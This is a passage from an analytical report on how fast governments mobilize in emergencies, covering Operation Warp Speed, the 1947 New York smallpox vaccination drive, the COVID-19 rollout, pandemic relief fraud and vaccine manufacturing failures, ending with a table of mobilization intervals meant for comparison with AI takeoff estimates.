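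(50% + 10%) × $10 billion = $6 billion

Covering both companies' costs directly would take only $2 billion. But a company whose costs are covered has less reason to finish quickly and may exaggerate those costs. D'Souza and colleagues draw on work by economists who suggested paying about 85% of costs in advance and tying the rest to success.

### Priority for supplies

Factories also needed chemicals, glass vials and disposable bags for growing cells. One manufacturer told GAO that it was waiting 4 to 12 weeks for items that, before the pandemic, had usually shipped within a week. By December 2020, the government had used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to put priority ratings on 18 supply contracts, so suppliers had to fill those orders ahead of unrated ones.

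In 1941 officials gave so many contracts the top rating that it no longer guaranteed delivery. Operation Warp Speed rated only eighteen contracts, few enough to avoid that problem. Each rated order presumably made another customer wait longer, so Robertson and Wu are right to recommend using the power sparingly.

Some shortages were of workers rather than materials. The State Department sped up visas for technicians needed to install foreign equipment, and the Defense Department was asked for 16 quality-control workers for two factories that had not yet found enough staff.

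### Six candidates on three technologies

Officials looked for vaccines with promising early data that could enter phase 3 between July and November 2020, and for companies that could make more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. They chose two candidates from each of three technologies:

- Pfizer and Moderna used messenger RNA (mRNA), genetic instructions that make a person's cells produce the coronavirus's spike protein, so that the immune system learns to recognize it.
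- Janssen and AstraZeneca used a viral vector, a harmless virus that carries similar instructions into cells.
- Novavax, and Sanofi working with GSK, injected the protein itself, with an ingredient that strengthens the immune response.

These methods saved time because none of them requires growing the coronavirus. Only the third had previously produced a licensed vaccine of the kind GAO compared.

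D’Souza and colleagues use a thought experiment to show why the mixture mattered. They take 20 leading candidates from 2020 and estimates of each one's chance of success, and ask which four would be most likely to include at least one that worked. The four with the best individual chances each had 28.8%. If their failures were independent, the chance of at least one success would be one minus the chance that all four fail:

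1 − (1 − 0.288)⁴ = 74.3%

But three of the four used inactivated virus, meaning coronavirus killed so that it cannot cause disease. If that technology did not work against COVID-19, all three would fail.

A simpler hypothetical example shows how much sharing a technology can reduce the chance of success. Suppose a technology has a 50% chance of working against the virus, and if it works, each candidate using it has a 60% chance of success. Each candidate then has a 30% chance overall. With three independent candidates at 30%, the chance of at least one success would be 66%. With three that share the technology, it would be 47% (0.5 × (1 − 0.4³)), and adding more such candidates could not raise it above 50%.

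The table shows the effect of replacing one of the three inactivated-virus candidates with the best mRNA candidate, whose own chance was only 21.6%. The 71.7% is calculated from the individual estimates, and the other figures come from D'Souza and colleagues.

| Four candidates | Chance of a success if failures are independent | Chance once shared failures count |
|---|---|---|
| Three inactivated-virus, one viral-vector | 74.3% | 63.1% |
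| Two inactivated-virus, one viral-vector, one mRNA | 71.7% | 65.8% |

Because the candidates' failures are not independent, replacing a stronger candidate with a weaker one adds 2.7 percentage points to the chance of getting a vaccine, though it would be a mistake if they were. A gain of that size is worth billions of dollars when a vaccine could prevent trillions in losses.

Each additional candidate added less to the chance of at least one success. All 20 together had an 87.3% chance, of which the twentieth added 0.2 percentage points. Some economists still urged the government to back 15 to 20 candidates. They had a good argument on cost alone, but every extra trial and factory would have competed for the same vials and technicians.

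Testing the candidates one at a time would have been cheaper, because the government could have stopped paying after the first success. But if each took a year, the fourth would have been ready only after four years.

The program differed from the thought experiment in backing no inactivated-virus vaccine. Four of its six candidates eventually won authorization or approval in the United States. That is better than the estimates suggest, but one pandemic isn't enough to tell whether the estimates were too low or the program was lucky. Some experts had put the chance of an mRNA vaccine close to zero, but most Americans received one of the two mRNA vaccines.

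### Decades of earlier work

Moderna and its partners finished the design in two days by building on many years of research. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman of the University of Pennsylvania found a way to alter mRNA that made it more useful in medicine. From 2010 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky military research, supported work on mRNA vaccines because soldiers might need quick protection from an unfamiliar disease. Large drug companies declined to invest, but DARPA gave Moderna $25 million in 2013. In 2019 the company reported positive early results in people for a vaccine against chikungunya, a disease spread by mosquitoes.

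Scientists had also studied related coronaviruses, including those that cause SARS and MERS. They knew that the spike protein was the right target and that it changes shape easily. They could hold it in the shape the immune system needs to recognize by altering two of its amino acids, and they made the same change to the new virus's spike protein as soon as they had the genetic sequence.

Companies could also reuse safety data. One company had more than ten earlier animal studies of vaccines made with the same technology and decided it did not need new ones before proceeding. According to *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure*, the government's phase 3 trial network could expand quickly after organizers conceived it in April 2020 because it grew out of existing resources.

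Counting from the 2005 discovery, it took 15 years to develop the first mRNA vaccine. Companies finished and tested it in the 11 months after January 2020, when most of the science was ready.

### What difference the program made

Pfizer offers a rough test of how much the government's development funding mattered. It was the only one of the six companies to refuse that funding, although it accepted an advance order for its vaccine. It started phase 3 on the same day as Moderna, which took the funding, and won authorization a week earlier. The first American authorization might therefore have come at about the same time without government spending on development.

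But Pfizer could afford large trials and new production lines, while a small company like Moderna might not have been able to raise enough money in time. Pfizer also benefited from a guaranteed buyer and the FDA's faster guidance. The comparison therefore doesn't show what would have happened without the program. The program probably did more to help later vaccines and increase the supply of doses in early 2021 than to bring forward the first authorization.

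### What the program could not do

Tabarrok thinks many people drew the wrong lesson from the program. He argues that it made no scientific discoveries, because all the key ideas behind mRNA vaccines were older. Governments already knew how to run trials, make vials and lift regulations, and the program did these things on a larger scale. It was also lucky, since Sanofi and GSK's vaccine failed, Novavax's was a modest success at best, and other vaccines the government could have backed failed too.

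He lists four conditions for repeating the program: known science, regulations that the government can lift, public benefits far larger than private profits, and people who are already motivated. Staff at Pfizer and Moderna worked extraordinarily hard because they believed it was the most important moment of their careers. He suggests that protecting the electrical grid from solar storms would meet the first three conditions, but that few people are eager to do it.

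Evidence from other programs supports his first condition. During the Second World War, an American commission developed a flu vaccine in under two years, using research from the 1930s. Similar crash programs against anthrax and other less understood diseases failed. Operation Warp Speed also paid for COVID-19 drugs, choosing several candidates and manufacturing some before trials had ended. The drug projects had smaller budgets, looser management, and mixed results, so they are a weaker test.

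American Affairs, a policy journal, is more hopeful and treats Operation Warp Speed as a model for American manufacturing. Dan Wattendorf, who started DARPA's mRNA vaccine program, told the journal that the agency had reduced the technical risk but nobody had supplied the capital to use the technology widely. This is compatible with Tabarrok's argument. A large government program can speed up a technology that is nearly ready and short of money, but it is much less likely to help one that still needs a discovery.

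### A virus that kept changing

Like the bomber threat that SAGE was meant to meet, the coronavirus could adapt. Officials knew it might mutate and could have backed vaccines aimed at a second part of the virus, which would have been harder for it to evade. They chose to target only the original version. D'Souza and colleagues cautiously defend that choice because a harder target could have delayed the first doses or led to complete failure.

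The vaccines were ready in less than a year, before the virus had changed enough to make them ineffective, whereas SAGE took more than a decade to complete. But mutations soon weakened the antibody drugs that the program had funded. Slaoui left in February 2021, and the program quickly returned to more ordinary procedures. D'Souza and colleagues write that the program struggled to coordinate vaccines against new variants, and *Maintaining Warp Speed* criticizes it for being temporary, reactive and limited to COVID-19.

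## Vaccinating a whole population

Americans outside the trials began receiving a COVID-19 vaccine on 14 December 2020, and half the population was fully vaccinated by early August 2021. This took about eight months, longer than the 210 days from the launch of Operation Warp Speed to the first authorization. In 1947, New York City claimed to have vaccinated about four-fifths of its people against smallpox in 29 days.

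### A missed diagnosis

Eugene Le Bar, a merchant from Maine, arrived in New York by bus from Mexico on 1 March 1947. Hospital doctors thought his rash was a reaction to headache medicine, and he died on 10 March. Two people who had been in the same hospital, a 22-month-old girl and an orderly named Ishmael Acosta, then came in with similar symptoms, as Marshall recounts in *The Last Mass Vaccine Campaign in New York City*. The city tentatively diagnosed smallpox on 28 March, and laboratory results confirmed it on 4 April.

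The recognition interval was 34 days from Le Bar's arrival to the laboratory result, or 27 days to the first suspicion. The health commissioner, Israel Weinstein, said in an interview that few doctors in New York had ever seen a case of smallpox (reposted on a blog as *New York City's Smallpox Scare*, 2021). The city's last smallpox death had been in 1912.

The decision took less than a day. On 4 April Weinstein urged everyone who had not been vaccinated since childhood to get vaccinated again, partly because the Easter Parade was two days away and would draw huge crowds. Deployment took almost no time either, since the vaccine was long established and the city had about half a million doses in stock.

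### Clinics, crowds and a shortage

The city opened 179 free vaccination sites in places such as hospitals, schools and police stations, according to Hollander, a genealogist who has written about Weinstein. Red Cross volunteers and off-duty police officers helped run them, and wartime air raid wardens went door to door. The city estimated that more than 600,000 people came in the first week, although the New York Times was still covering the story on page 21.

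On 13 April the outbreak reached the front page, after Acosta's wife, Carmen, became the second person to die. Mayor William O'Dwyer urged all 7.8 million residents to get vaccinated, and on 16 April the Times reported that the clinics had run out of vaccine. According to *The 1947 Smallpox Vaccination Campaign in New York City, Revisited* (Sepkowitz, 2004), the city had distributed 1.2 million doses by then. The Army and Navy had supplied almost 800,000 of them and the city's laboratories about 400,000. Private laboratories had sent only 42,000, far fewer than they had promised. Police had to disperse a crowd of several hundred at one site, and officials who had been telling people to hurry now assured them that a few days' delay was safe. More than a million doses arrived the next day.

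By then the outbreak was probably over. On 15 April investigators reported that all known cases were linked and that tracing and vaccinating patients' contacts had in all likelihood stopped the spread. This method, called ring vaccination, needs far fewer doses than vaccinating a whole city. The city declared the outbreak over on 24 April, with 12 cases and two deaths, and closed its last clinic on 3 May.

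Most of the vaccinations therefore came too late to have ended the outbreak. Weinstein still had reason to continue, because investigators might have missed a case. In a radio broadcast summarized in WNYC's *Smallpox in New York City* (2000), he compared the situation to a small fire with flammable material around it.

### How many people got the vaccine?

The usual figure for the number of people vaccinated is 6.35 million, but Sepkowitz got about 2.5 million when he added up the daily counts in the New York Times. The paper's running totals were also inconsistent. On 21 April it gave a total of 3.45 million, and the next day it reported 200,000 more vaccinations but a total of 4.4 million, leaving about 750,000 unexplained. A state health official's estimate, printed in the New Zealand news item *Millions Vaccinated* (Chronicle (Levin), 1947), falls between 2.5 million and 6.35 million.

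| Estimate | People | Share of 7.8 million residents |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of daily newspaper counts | 2.5 million | 32% |
| Newspaper's running total, 21 April | 3.45 million | 44% |
| State official, about 26 April | 4.5 million | 58% |
| City's final total | 6.35 million | 81% |

Sepkowitz suggests that officials may have added up their figures unsystematically. Late reports could also explain part of the gap, because the city gave doses to private doctors, who may not have reported their numbers every day.

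The vaccine supply offers another check on the official total. The city had used 1.2 million doses by 16 April, so it needed about 5 million more to reach that total. The Forward reports that Weinstein was promising 5 million more within ten days, which would have been just enough if every dose had arrived and been used. But the private laboratories had already broken one promise, and the doses Marshall lists add up to only about three million. *Mass Smallpox Vaccination and Cardiac Deaths, New York City, 1947* (Thorpe, Mostashari and colleagues, 2004) uses the official total and puts the peak at 500,000 to 1 million people a day, but it takes that total from Weinstein's own article, so it does not confirm it independently.

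The official total is possible but poorly supported, and 3 to 5 million seems safer. At the lowest estimate, 2.5 million, New York may not have finished its coverage interval. Only a quarter of the population had been vaccinated beforehand, according to the National Library of Medicine, so coverage would have reached 57% at most, and less if some people were getting a second vaccination.

### Deaths and injuries

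Weinstein said that the vaccine had not killed anyone. Doctors had blamed it for two deaths from a brain disease, but autopsies showed that the diagnosis was wrong in both cases. The National Library of Medicine, however, counts six deaths from vaccine complications, compared with two from smallpox.

Judging by later data, the vaccinations probably caused some deaths. *Complications of smallpox vaccination, 1968*, a national survey, found about one death per million first vaccinations and less than a tenth of that risk for people vaccinated before. If all 6.35 million New Yorkers had been getting their first vaccination, about six deaths would be expected. Many had been vaccinated before, so the expected number is lower, although the survey describes its rates as minimum estimates.

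Thorpe and colleagues looked for a larger toll by comparing New York's death certificates for the spring of 1947 with those for 1946 and 1948. In the two weeks of greatest risk, the cardiac death rate was 1.01 times normal, which is no real difference. Their method could reliably detect a rise of 5%, or roughly 75 of the 1,545 cardiac deaths in those weeks. It could therefore rule out a large increase in deaths but could not distinguish six deaths from none.

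Another study, *The Effect of Smallpox Vaccination During Pregnancy*, followed 4,172 women vaccinated in the first three months of pregnancy. Of these women, 1.63% had babies with malformations, compared with 1.37% of unvaccinated women. Chance could easily explain a difference that small.

Whether the risk was worth taking depends on what would have happened otherwise. Weinstein calculated that an epidemic as severe as New York's in 1901 would have killed 902 people. That is a good argument for the appeal of 4 April, when nobody knew how far the virus had spread, but a weaker one for vaccinating millions of people after 15 April, when investigators already thought ring vaccination had worked.

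### The COVID-19 rollout

In late 2020 American officials aimed to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December. By then the government had delivered about 12 million doses, but fewer than 3 million people had received one, according to the official count. The bottleneck was giving the injections. Doctors and nurses were already working around the clock with COVID-19 patients, as Fortune (2021) reported, and people waiting in line had to stay apart. State and local officials often did not know how many doses they would receive or when, according to GAO's *Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021). In September 2020 GAO had recommended that the health department set a date for sharing a national distribution plan.

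Supply then limited vaccination. The 63.7 million doses companies had released by 31 January were enough to give two doses to about 32 million people, a tenth of the population. By 27 March, the government had distributed 180.6 million doses, and health workers had given 147.8 million of them. About 91.7 million people had received at least one dose, but only 50.1 million were fully vaccinated.

The other 41.6 million were waiting for a second dose. The government counted people as fully vaccinated two weeks after their last injection. For the Pfizer vaccine, with three weeks between doses, full vaccination took at least five weeks from the first injection. Even if every American had received a first dose on the same day, the country would have needed more than a month to reach full coverage.

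Vaccinations peaked in mid-April at more than 3 million doses a day. By early May, several states were turning down part of the vaccine the federal government had set aside for them, so demand had fallen below supply in much of the country, though the timing varied from place to place. By September the government had acquired enough doses to fully vaccinate 373 million people, according to GAO's *HHS and DOD Transitioned Vaccine Responsibilities to HHS* (2022). That was more than the whole population, and the limit was now people's willingness to be vaccinated.

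### Comparing the two speeds

Because the United States has many more people than New York City, the fairest comparison is the number vaccinated per day for every thousand residents:

daily rate = people vaccinated ÷ days ÷ thousands of residents

For the city's official 1947 total, the calculation is 6,350,000 ÷ 29 ÷ 7,800, or about 28. The other rows use the same formula, with populations of 331 million for the United States and 8.8 million for New York City in 2020.

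| Campaign | People with at least one dose | Days | Daily rate per thousand residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 1947, official total | 6.35 million | 29 | 28 |
| New York 1947, newspaper counts | 2.5 million | 29 | 11 |
| United States, 14 December 2020 to 27 March 2021 | 91.7 million | 104 | 2.7 |
| New York City, 15 December 2020 to 14 January 2021 | 0.3 million | 31 | 1.1 |

The last row counts doses, most of which were first doses. Relative to population, New York in 1947 vaccinated about ten times as fast as the United States did in 2021, using the official total for New York, or about four times as fast using the lowest estimate. The US peak in April 2021, about 10 doses per thousand residents a day including second doses, was close to the lowest estimate of New York's average in 1947.

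In January 2021, Marshall thought New York City might vaccinate ten million people in a little over a year if its daily rate rose and it had enough vaccine. The most doses the city had given in one day was 24,289. At that pace, it would have taken more than 13 months to give ten million people one dose each, and more than two years to give them two.

### Why 1947 was faster

Supply explains most of the difference during the first winter. If the United States had given first doses at the lower New York rate, it would have needed about 3.6 million a day, and all the doses released by 31 January would have lasted less than 18 days. New York's own stock covered only about 6% of its residents, but the armed forces had large reserves and seven American companies were already making the vaccine. This head start is much harder to create for a new disease, because a vaccine has to be developed before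 anyone can stockpile it.

The COVID-19 vaccines were also harder to give. Most people needed two appointments instead of one, and few clinics could at first store the Pfizer vaccine for long, because it had to be kept at about −70°C. Sites had to check each person's eligibility, because health workers and nursing home residents came first.

Those priority rules slowed vaccination but probably saved lives. Americans aged 65 and over were about a sixth of the population but about four-fifths of those who had died of COVID-19. A campaign that reached them first could prevent most deaths long before it had vaccinated most people. The share of the whole population vaccinated therefore understates how quickly the American campaign protected those in most danger. Smallpox in 1947 threatened people of every age, so New York had less reason to vaccinate some age groups first.

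Once there was enough vaccine, turnout depended most on whether people believed the disease was dangerous. History of Vaccines attributes the turnout in 1947 partly to a familiar vaccine, a disease people feared and open communication from Weinstein. By his figures, smallpox killed 20% of the adults and 40% of the children who caught it. But the outbreak killed only two people in New York, whereas COVID-19 had killed more than 545,000 Americans by 27 March 2021, so the number of deaths cannot explain why New Yorkers in 1947 were more eager to be vaccinated.

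In 1976, New York City's swine flu campaign had money, staff and leadership equivalent to those of its 1947 smallpox campaign but vaccinated only about a tenth as many people, according to Imperato's *Reflections on New York City's 1947 Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2015). The gap would still be large even if the 1947 total is too high. Good organization evidently could not make up for weak demand in 1976.

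New York also saved time in 1947 by telling people less. Weinstein assured residents that vaccination was painless and advised an ice bag for a sore arm. Sepkowitz contrasts this with the American smallpox program of the early 2000s, in which volunteers attended lectures, had a long interview and signed a form accepting the risks. A modern health department could reuse the clinics and the slogan, but it could not responsibly vaccinate people with so little explanation.

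### Coverage in poorer countries

By 27 March 2021, about 28% of Americans had received at least one dose. Low-income countries as a group reached about the same share in early 2023. Wealthy governments had bought much of the early supply, and the United States alone had purchased 1.2 billion doses by 1 April 2021, more than three for each resident. When more vaccine arrived in poorer countries, many health services lacked the staff and refrigeration to give it quickly. By then a large share of the population had probably already caught the virus, so each dose prevented fewer deaths than it would have in 2021.

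## Controlling waste, fraud and safety failures

New York vaccinated people quickly in 1947 partly because it told them little about the risks, and Operation Warp Speed ordered doses of vaccines that might have failed. Most fast mobilizations involve shortcuts like these. Some of the money is stolen or spent on things nobody can use, and a rushed product can injure the people it was meant to protect. Planners can limit this harm by choosing checks that take far less time than others.

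### What a day is worth

D’Souza and colleagues put the cost of Operation Warp Speed at about $18 billion and cite an estimate that the pandemic cost $26 billion a day in 2020 and 2021. Dividing the first figure by the second gives:

18 ÷ 26 = 0.69 days, or about 17 hours

If the program ended the pandemic's losses one day sooner, it paid for itself. The preliminary draft gives 12 hours, which would fit a program costing $13 billion.

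That is too generous, because losses continued for months after the first vaccinations. A more careful estimate uses the model in which having the program's factories three months sooner was worth $390 billion to the United States, or about $4.3 billion a day over 90 days. At that rate, the program had to save a little over four days to cover its cost.

By the same figure, a check that delays every dose by a day is worthwhile only if it prevents more than $4.3 billion of harm. If inspectors can carry out the check while everybody is waiting for trial results, it delays no doses and only has to prevent more harm than it costs to perform.

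The calculation justifies waste only if it saves time, and it leaves out what the money would otherwise have paid for. Officials moved $6 billion to the program from the Strategic National Stockpile, the government's reserve of emergency medical supplies, which would have spent it on protective equipment and ventilators. Another $300 million came from an advertising campaign at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

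### Destroyed vaccines and unusable equipment

The largest known waste in the vaccine program happened at a Baltimore factory owned by Emergent BioSolutions, which made vaccines for Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca. In April 2020, government inspectors found failing quality systems, untrained staff and poor protection against contamination there. The government still gave Emergent a $628 million contract on 24 May, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022). House Democrats wrote this report about a contract awarded by a Republican administration, but they relied heavily on the company's own e-mails.

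On 11 June the FDA told Emergent that it did not consider the factory ready for commercial production. An Emergent executive wrote privately that saying its quality systems had "room to improve" was "a huge understatement." The company began making AstraZeneca's vaccine in late July without fixing all the problems. That autumn it lost seven batches to microbial contamination, and AstraZeneca's visiting experts blamed poor cleaning, among other causes.

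In February 2021, just before an FDA visit, Emergent BioSolutions employees removed tags marking batches of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine as having a possible quality problem. In March Emergent told the government that it had contaminated millions of doses, and production stopped from April to July. Later batches failed too, and *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022) raised the reported total of wasted doses to 525 million.

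| What happened to the doses | Millions |
|---|---|
| Made before the stoppage and released by the FDA | 180 |
| Made before the stoppage and destroyed for poor quality | 240 |
| Expired while in quarantine | 60 |
| Made after the restart and rejected | 225 |

About a quarter of the 705 million doses in the table were usable. Emergent received $330 million before the government ended the contract in November 2021. At $4.3 billion for each day of delay, that equals the cost of less than two hours. The lost doses mattered more than the money, especially in countries that were still short of vaccine.

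Starting early at Emergent's factory gained little, because the FDA authorized Johnson & Johnson's vaccine only in February 2021, seven months after production began, and never authorized AstraZeneca's. There was time to clean the factory, but that might not have been enough, since batches still failed after the three-month stoppage. Officials might have done better to look for another factory in June 2020, though the committees' findings don't establish whether one was available.

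The inspections had taken almost no time. Robert Kadlec, the health official who helped propose Operation Warp Speed, told investigators that nobody had informed him of the April findings before the contract was awarded. If so, requiring anyone signing a factory contract to read the latest inspection report first would have helped more than another inspection.

Testing before release did keep the contaminated doses from reaching the public, McKnight's Senior Living reported. The government permanently ended production of AstraZeneca's vaccine at the plant, and Johnson & Johnson later moved to end its agreement with the plant's operator.

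Britain wasted much more money on protective equipment. In 2020 its health department bought masks, gowns and gloves while other countries were competing for them. It later wrote off £8.7 billion of the £12.1 billion it spent in the first year of the pandemic. More than half of the write-off reflected the fall in prices after the shortage ended, which a buyer in a hurry could hardly have avoided. The rest covered equipment that was defective, unsuitable for hospitals or surplus. Officials also gave priority to suppliers recommended by ministers, members of parliament and other officials. About one in ten of those suppliers won a contract, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of the others. In 2022 the High Court ruled that this priority lane was unlawful.

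### How much relief money did thieves take?

Between 15 March and 4 April 2020, one in ten American workers filed for unemployment benefits. Congress responded with extra benefits, which the states paid out, and with two programs run by the Small Business Administration (SBA). The Paycheck Protection Program gave businesses forgivable loans, and the COVID-19 Economic Injury Disaster Loan program gave them low-interest ones.

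To pay quickly, officials and lawmakers dropped checks that the SBA had long used. In 2020 the agency did not compare applicants with Do Not Pay, a Treasury database of people and businesses that should not receive federal money. The law also barred it from checking applications against tax records. GAO had found by June 2020 that the SBA had no working plan for dealing with the risks to the Paycheck Protection Program, according to GAO's *Covid-19 Relief* (2025).

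Estimates of pandemic unemployment fraud vary widely. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimated that fraud took 11% to 15% of all unemployment benefits paid between April 2020 and May 2023. The Labor Department replied that the method "likely overestimates the level of fraud" but did not deny that fraud had been rampant, according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023).

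The SBA's *Protecting the Integrity of the Pandemic Relief Programs* (2023) estimated that 3% of $1.2 trillion in business aid had gone to likely fraud. Good Morning America reported that the agency's inspector general stood by a figure of $200 billion. Congress created the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee (PRAC) in March 2020 to oversee relief spending. Its June 2025 *Fraud Prevention Alert* gives a third estimate, which counts only payments to people whose Social Security numbers were invalid or did not match their other details.

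| Programs | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefits | $100–135 billion | Likely fraud, estimated by GAO |
| SBA loans and grants | $36 billion | Likely fraud, estimated by the SBA after reviews |
| SBA loans and grants | $200 billion | Potential fraud, estimated by the SBA's inspector general |
| Unemployment benefits and both loan programs | $79 billion | Payments on suspect Social Security numbers, estimated by PRAC |

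These figures overlap, so adding them together would count some of the fraud twice.

The SBA explains the gap between the second and third rows by saying that a first screening often flags legitimate cases. Its own screening flagged over $400 billion, and staff cleared most of the flagged cases on review. But skilled fraud can also look legitimate on review, and the SBA had reason to prefer a low figure. The true amount of fraud is probably between the two rows' figures.

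Recovering the money has been slow. By May 2023, states had recovered $1.2 billion in fraudulent unemployment payments, about 1% of the total GAO estimated. By then, prosecutors had won 526 convictions over the two SBA loan programs, while the SBA expected to refer 744,000 loans and grants to its inspector general as likely fraud. When so little is recovered, checks before payment are worth far more than investigations afterwards.

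### Was the fraud a necessary price?

In March 2020, officials could reasonably argue that a closed restaurant needed money within weeks and that careful checking would bankrupt honest owners. That argument is strongest against slow checks, such as having a person read every application, and much weaker against automatic ones.

PRAC tested one of these on a random sample of 662,000 records from 67.5 million funded applications. It sent the names, Social Security numbers and any available dates of birth to the Social Security Administration, which reported only whether the details matched and shared no personal records. This took less than a week. About 4% did not match, and from these PRAC estimated that the programs had paid $79 billion to applicants using 1.4 million suspect numbers, with about $70 billion of it coming from the two loan programs.

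A government using this check could immediately pay the 96% of applicants who passed and look more closely at the rest. Some honest people would wait longer because they had used a nickname or swapped their first and last names. The check would also miss thieves who had stolen a complete set of details. In the Paycheck Protection Program, it caught fewer cases than it might have because the form did not ask for a date of birth, which would have taken each applicant a few seconds to enter.

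At the pace of the week-long test, checking all 67.5 million applications would take about two years. The work is automatic and could probably go faster, so the test doesn't show how long a full check would take. In *Statement of Kenneth R. Dieffenbach* (2026), PRAC's director told Congress that a newer screening tool can review about 20,000 applications a second, which would cover all 67.5 million in under an hour. The tool is a prototype and Dieffenbach was describing his own agency's work, so its accuracy in a real emergency is unknown.

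In 2021, the SBA brought back the Do Not Pay check and began using tax records for its disaster loans. It attributes 86% of its likely fraud, about $31 billion, to the first nine months of the pandemic. That is about 4% of the $742 billion paid out mostly in mid-2020. The remaining $5 billion is about 1% of the $455 billion that followed. Two programs that the SBA designed in 2021, for restaurants and for theaters and other venues, had estimated fraud rates below 1%.

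The comparison somewhat overstates how well the checks worked. The 2021 programs were more targeted, and their applicants may have been easier to verify. The SBA was also judging its own work, and it blamed the previous administration for the early mistakes. Even so, it was able to check applicants against Do Not Pay before paying them and still distribute hundreds of billions of dollars. Skipping that check in 2020 let through more than 57,000 loans worth $3.6 billion.

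Some fraud was therefore unavoidable. For example, an identity check cannot catch a real business owner who exaggerates the payroll. Other fraud was avoidable even in March 2020, because Do Not Pay already existed and Congress could have allowed the use of tax records. An identity check would have been harder to set up in time, because agencies need a legal agreement before they can share such data, and PRAC warns that negotiating one can be lengthy. Officials who began in March might have waited months, but an agreement signed in 2019 would have given them a fast check from the start. Signing agreements in advance is another way to get a head start, and it is cheap, since PRAC itself runs on about $18.5 million a year.

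The unemployment system had drawn similar warnings. GAO reported that it had made 26 recommendations about the system since 2018, and that the Labor Department had not fully carried out 16 of them by 2023.

### Investigating during the war

During the Second World War, a Senate committee chaired by Senator Harry Truman investigated defense contracts while factories were still filling them. Some companies were breaking the limits on civilian production or selling the government poor steel. In Linden, New Jersey, builders built homes in 1942 for workers at the nearby Kearny shipyards. Roofs blew off in the wind, and leaking foundations let up to four feet of water into the basements. The Justice Department prosecuted after the committee investigated the project.

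Biddle and Biddle argue that the committee's aggressive but fair investigations helped sustain the war effort by reassuring the public. Nobody can separate that effect from that of Pearl Harbor, which had already united the country. The committee's more certain advantage was that it investigated while work was still under way. An investigator who found a leaking house in 1942 could still change how builders put up the next thousand, whereas PRAC published its identity test about five years after the first payments.

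Publicity may also help control corruption. D'Souza and colleagues suggest that officials could work more closely with vaccine companies in 2020 because the press was watching the FDA so closely that it would probably have noticed any corruption. Relief payments were spread over millions of applicants, too many for reporters to watch.

### When the protection does harm

Careless work can also slow a response. Early in 2020 the CDC sent out contaminated coronavirus test kits that gave false positive results. By 17 March the United States had tested 125 people per million, while South Korea, which had found its first case at about the same time, had tested more than 5,000 per million. The faulty kits were only one reason for this gap. The CDC had also restricted who could be tested because laboratory capacity was limited.

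During World War II, American shipyards built about 2,700 Liberty cargo ships, saving time by welding the hull plates together instead of riveting them. A crack in a riveted hull usually stops at the edge of a plate, but in a welded hull it can continue into the next. The steel also became brittle in cold water, and cracks often started at the square corners of the cargo hatches. Hundreds of welded ships developed fractures, and a few broke in two. Engineers rounded the hatch corners and added riveted strips to stop cracks from spreading. The yards could still weld the hulls, so they kept most of the speed.

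Too little testing allowed unsafe polio vaccine to reach the public in 1955. That April, the American government licensed Jonas Salk's vaccine within hours of hearing that a large trial had succeeded. Manufacturers tested their own batches to check that the virus was dead, and officials relied largely on the companies' records. Some batches from Cutter Laboratories in California still contained live virus. They paralyzed more than 100 people, including relatives infected by vaccinated children, and killed ten.

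Doctors noticed that the paralysis often began in the injected limb. The government withdrew Cutter's polio vaccine about two weeks after licensing it, then briefly halted the whole program and resumed it with stricter tests and closer inspection. Independent tests of each manufacturer's first batches would have delayed the start, but the halt also delayed vaccination.

In the 1976 swine flu campaign, the error was the decision to vaccinate. In February a new influenza virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. President Gerald Ford announced in March that the government would vaccinate every American, and injections began in October. By mid-December more than 40 million people had been vaccinated, and doctors were reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated,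 or about 400 in all. The government stopped the campaign, and the expected epidemic never came.

A trial of a few thousand people could not have found such a rare effect, so longer testing would probably not have helped. It would have helped to decide separately whether to make the vaccine and whether to give it. Manufacturers could have produced the doses that summer while health officials watched for the virus outside Fort Dix. By October officials had found no sign that it was spreading, and they could have left the vaccine in storage. If the epidemic had then arrived, the country would have lost only the weeks it takes to vaccinate people, because the vaccine, which takes months to make, would have been ready.

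## Mobilization times beside AI takeoff estimates

When a vaccine is already in storage, only the coverage interval remains, but most emergencies go through all four intervals. Comparing these cases with an AI takeoff requires putting them on one scale first.

### The four intervals in eight cases

| Case | Recognition | Decision | Deployment | Coverage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British stay-at-home order, 2020 | 43 days | 10 days | Same day | Days | About 2 months |
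| New York smallpox vaccination, 1947 | 34 days | Under 1 day | Almost none | Up to 29 days, by the city's count | About 2 months |
| DNS repair, 2008 | Up to 3 months | One meeting | 99 days | Under 29 days | Up to 7 months |
| American COVID-19 vaccination, 2020–21 | 19 days | 106 days | 210 days | About 8 months | About 19 months |
| British radar, 1934–39 | Under 1 year | 13 months | 33 months | 12 months | About 5 years |
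| American war production, 1938–43 | 23 months | About 7 months | About 23 months | About 12 months | 65 months |
| Federal Y2K repairs, 1980s–1998 | About 10 years | 22–30 months | Overlapped with decision | 18 months, overlapping | About 13 years |
| SAGE, 1949–63 | Under 1 month | 43 months | 62 months | About 59 months | About 14 years |

Several of these lengths depend on which dates are chosen. The war production row starts in mid-1938, treats the money as committed at the end of 1940 and ends when output peaked. The radar row starts with the 1934 exercises in which most bombers got through. The Y2K row ends in November 1998, when agencies had 61% of their important systems ready. Programmers began repairing systems before Congress voted emergency money, so the intervals in that row overlap.

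Recognition took longest where people already had the protection they needed or knew how to make it. It took 43 of the 53 days before the British stay-at-home order and roughly a decade in the Y2K case. Deployment took longest when engineers had to design and build something, as with radar, SAGE and the DNS repair. For war production, recognition and deployment took about the same time, and for the COVID-19 vaccines, coverage took slightly longer than deployment.

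The decision interval was never the longest. It came closest in SAGE, at 43 months, but engineers spent part of that time developing the design the Air Force chose. In nearly every case, though, at least a fifth of the total time passed before anyone committed money and authority, and a government could save that time without engineers working faster.

### Missing failures

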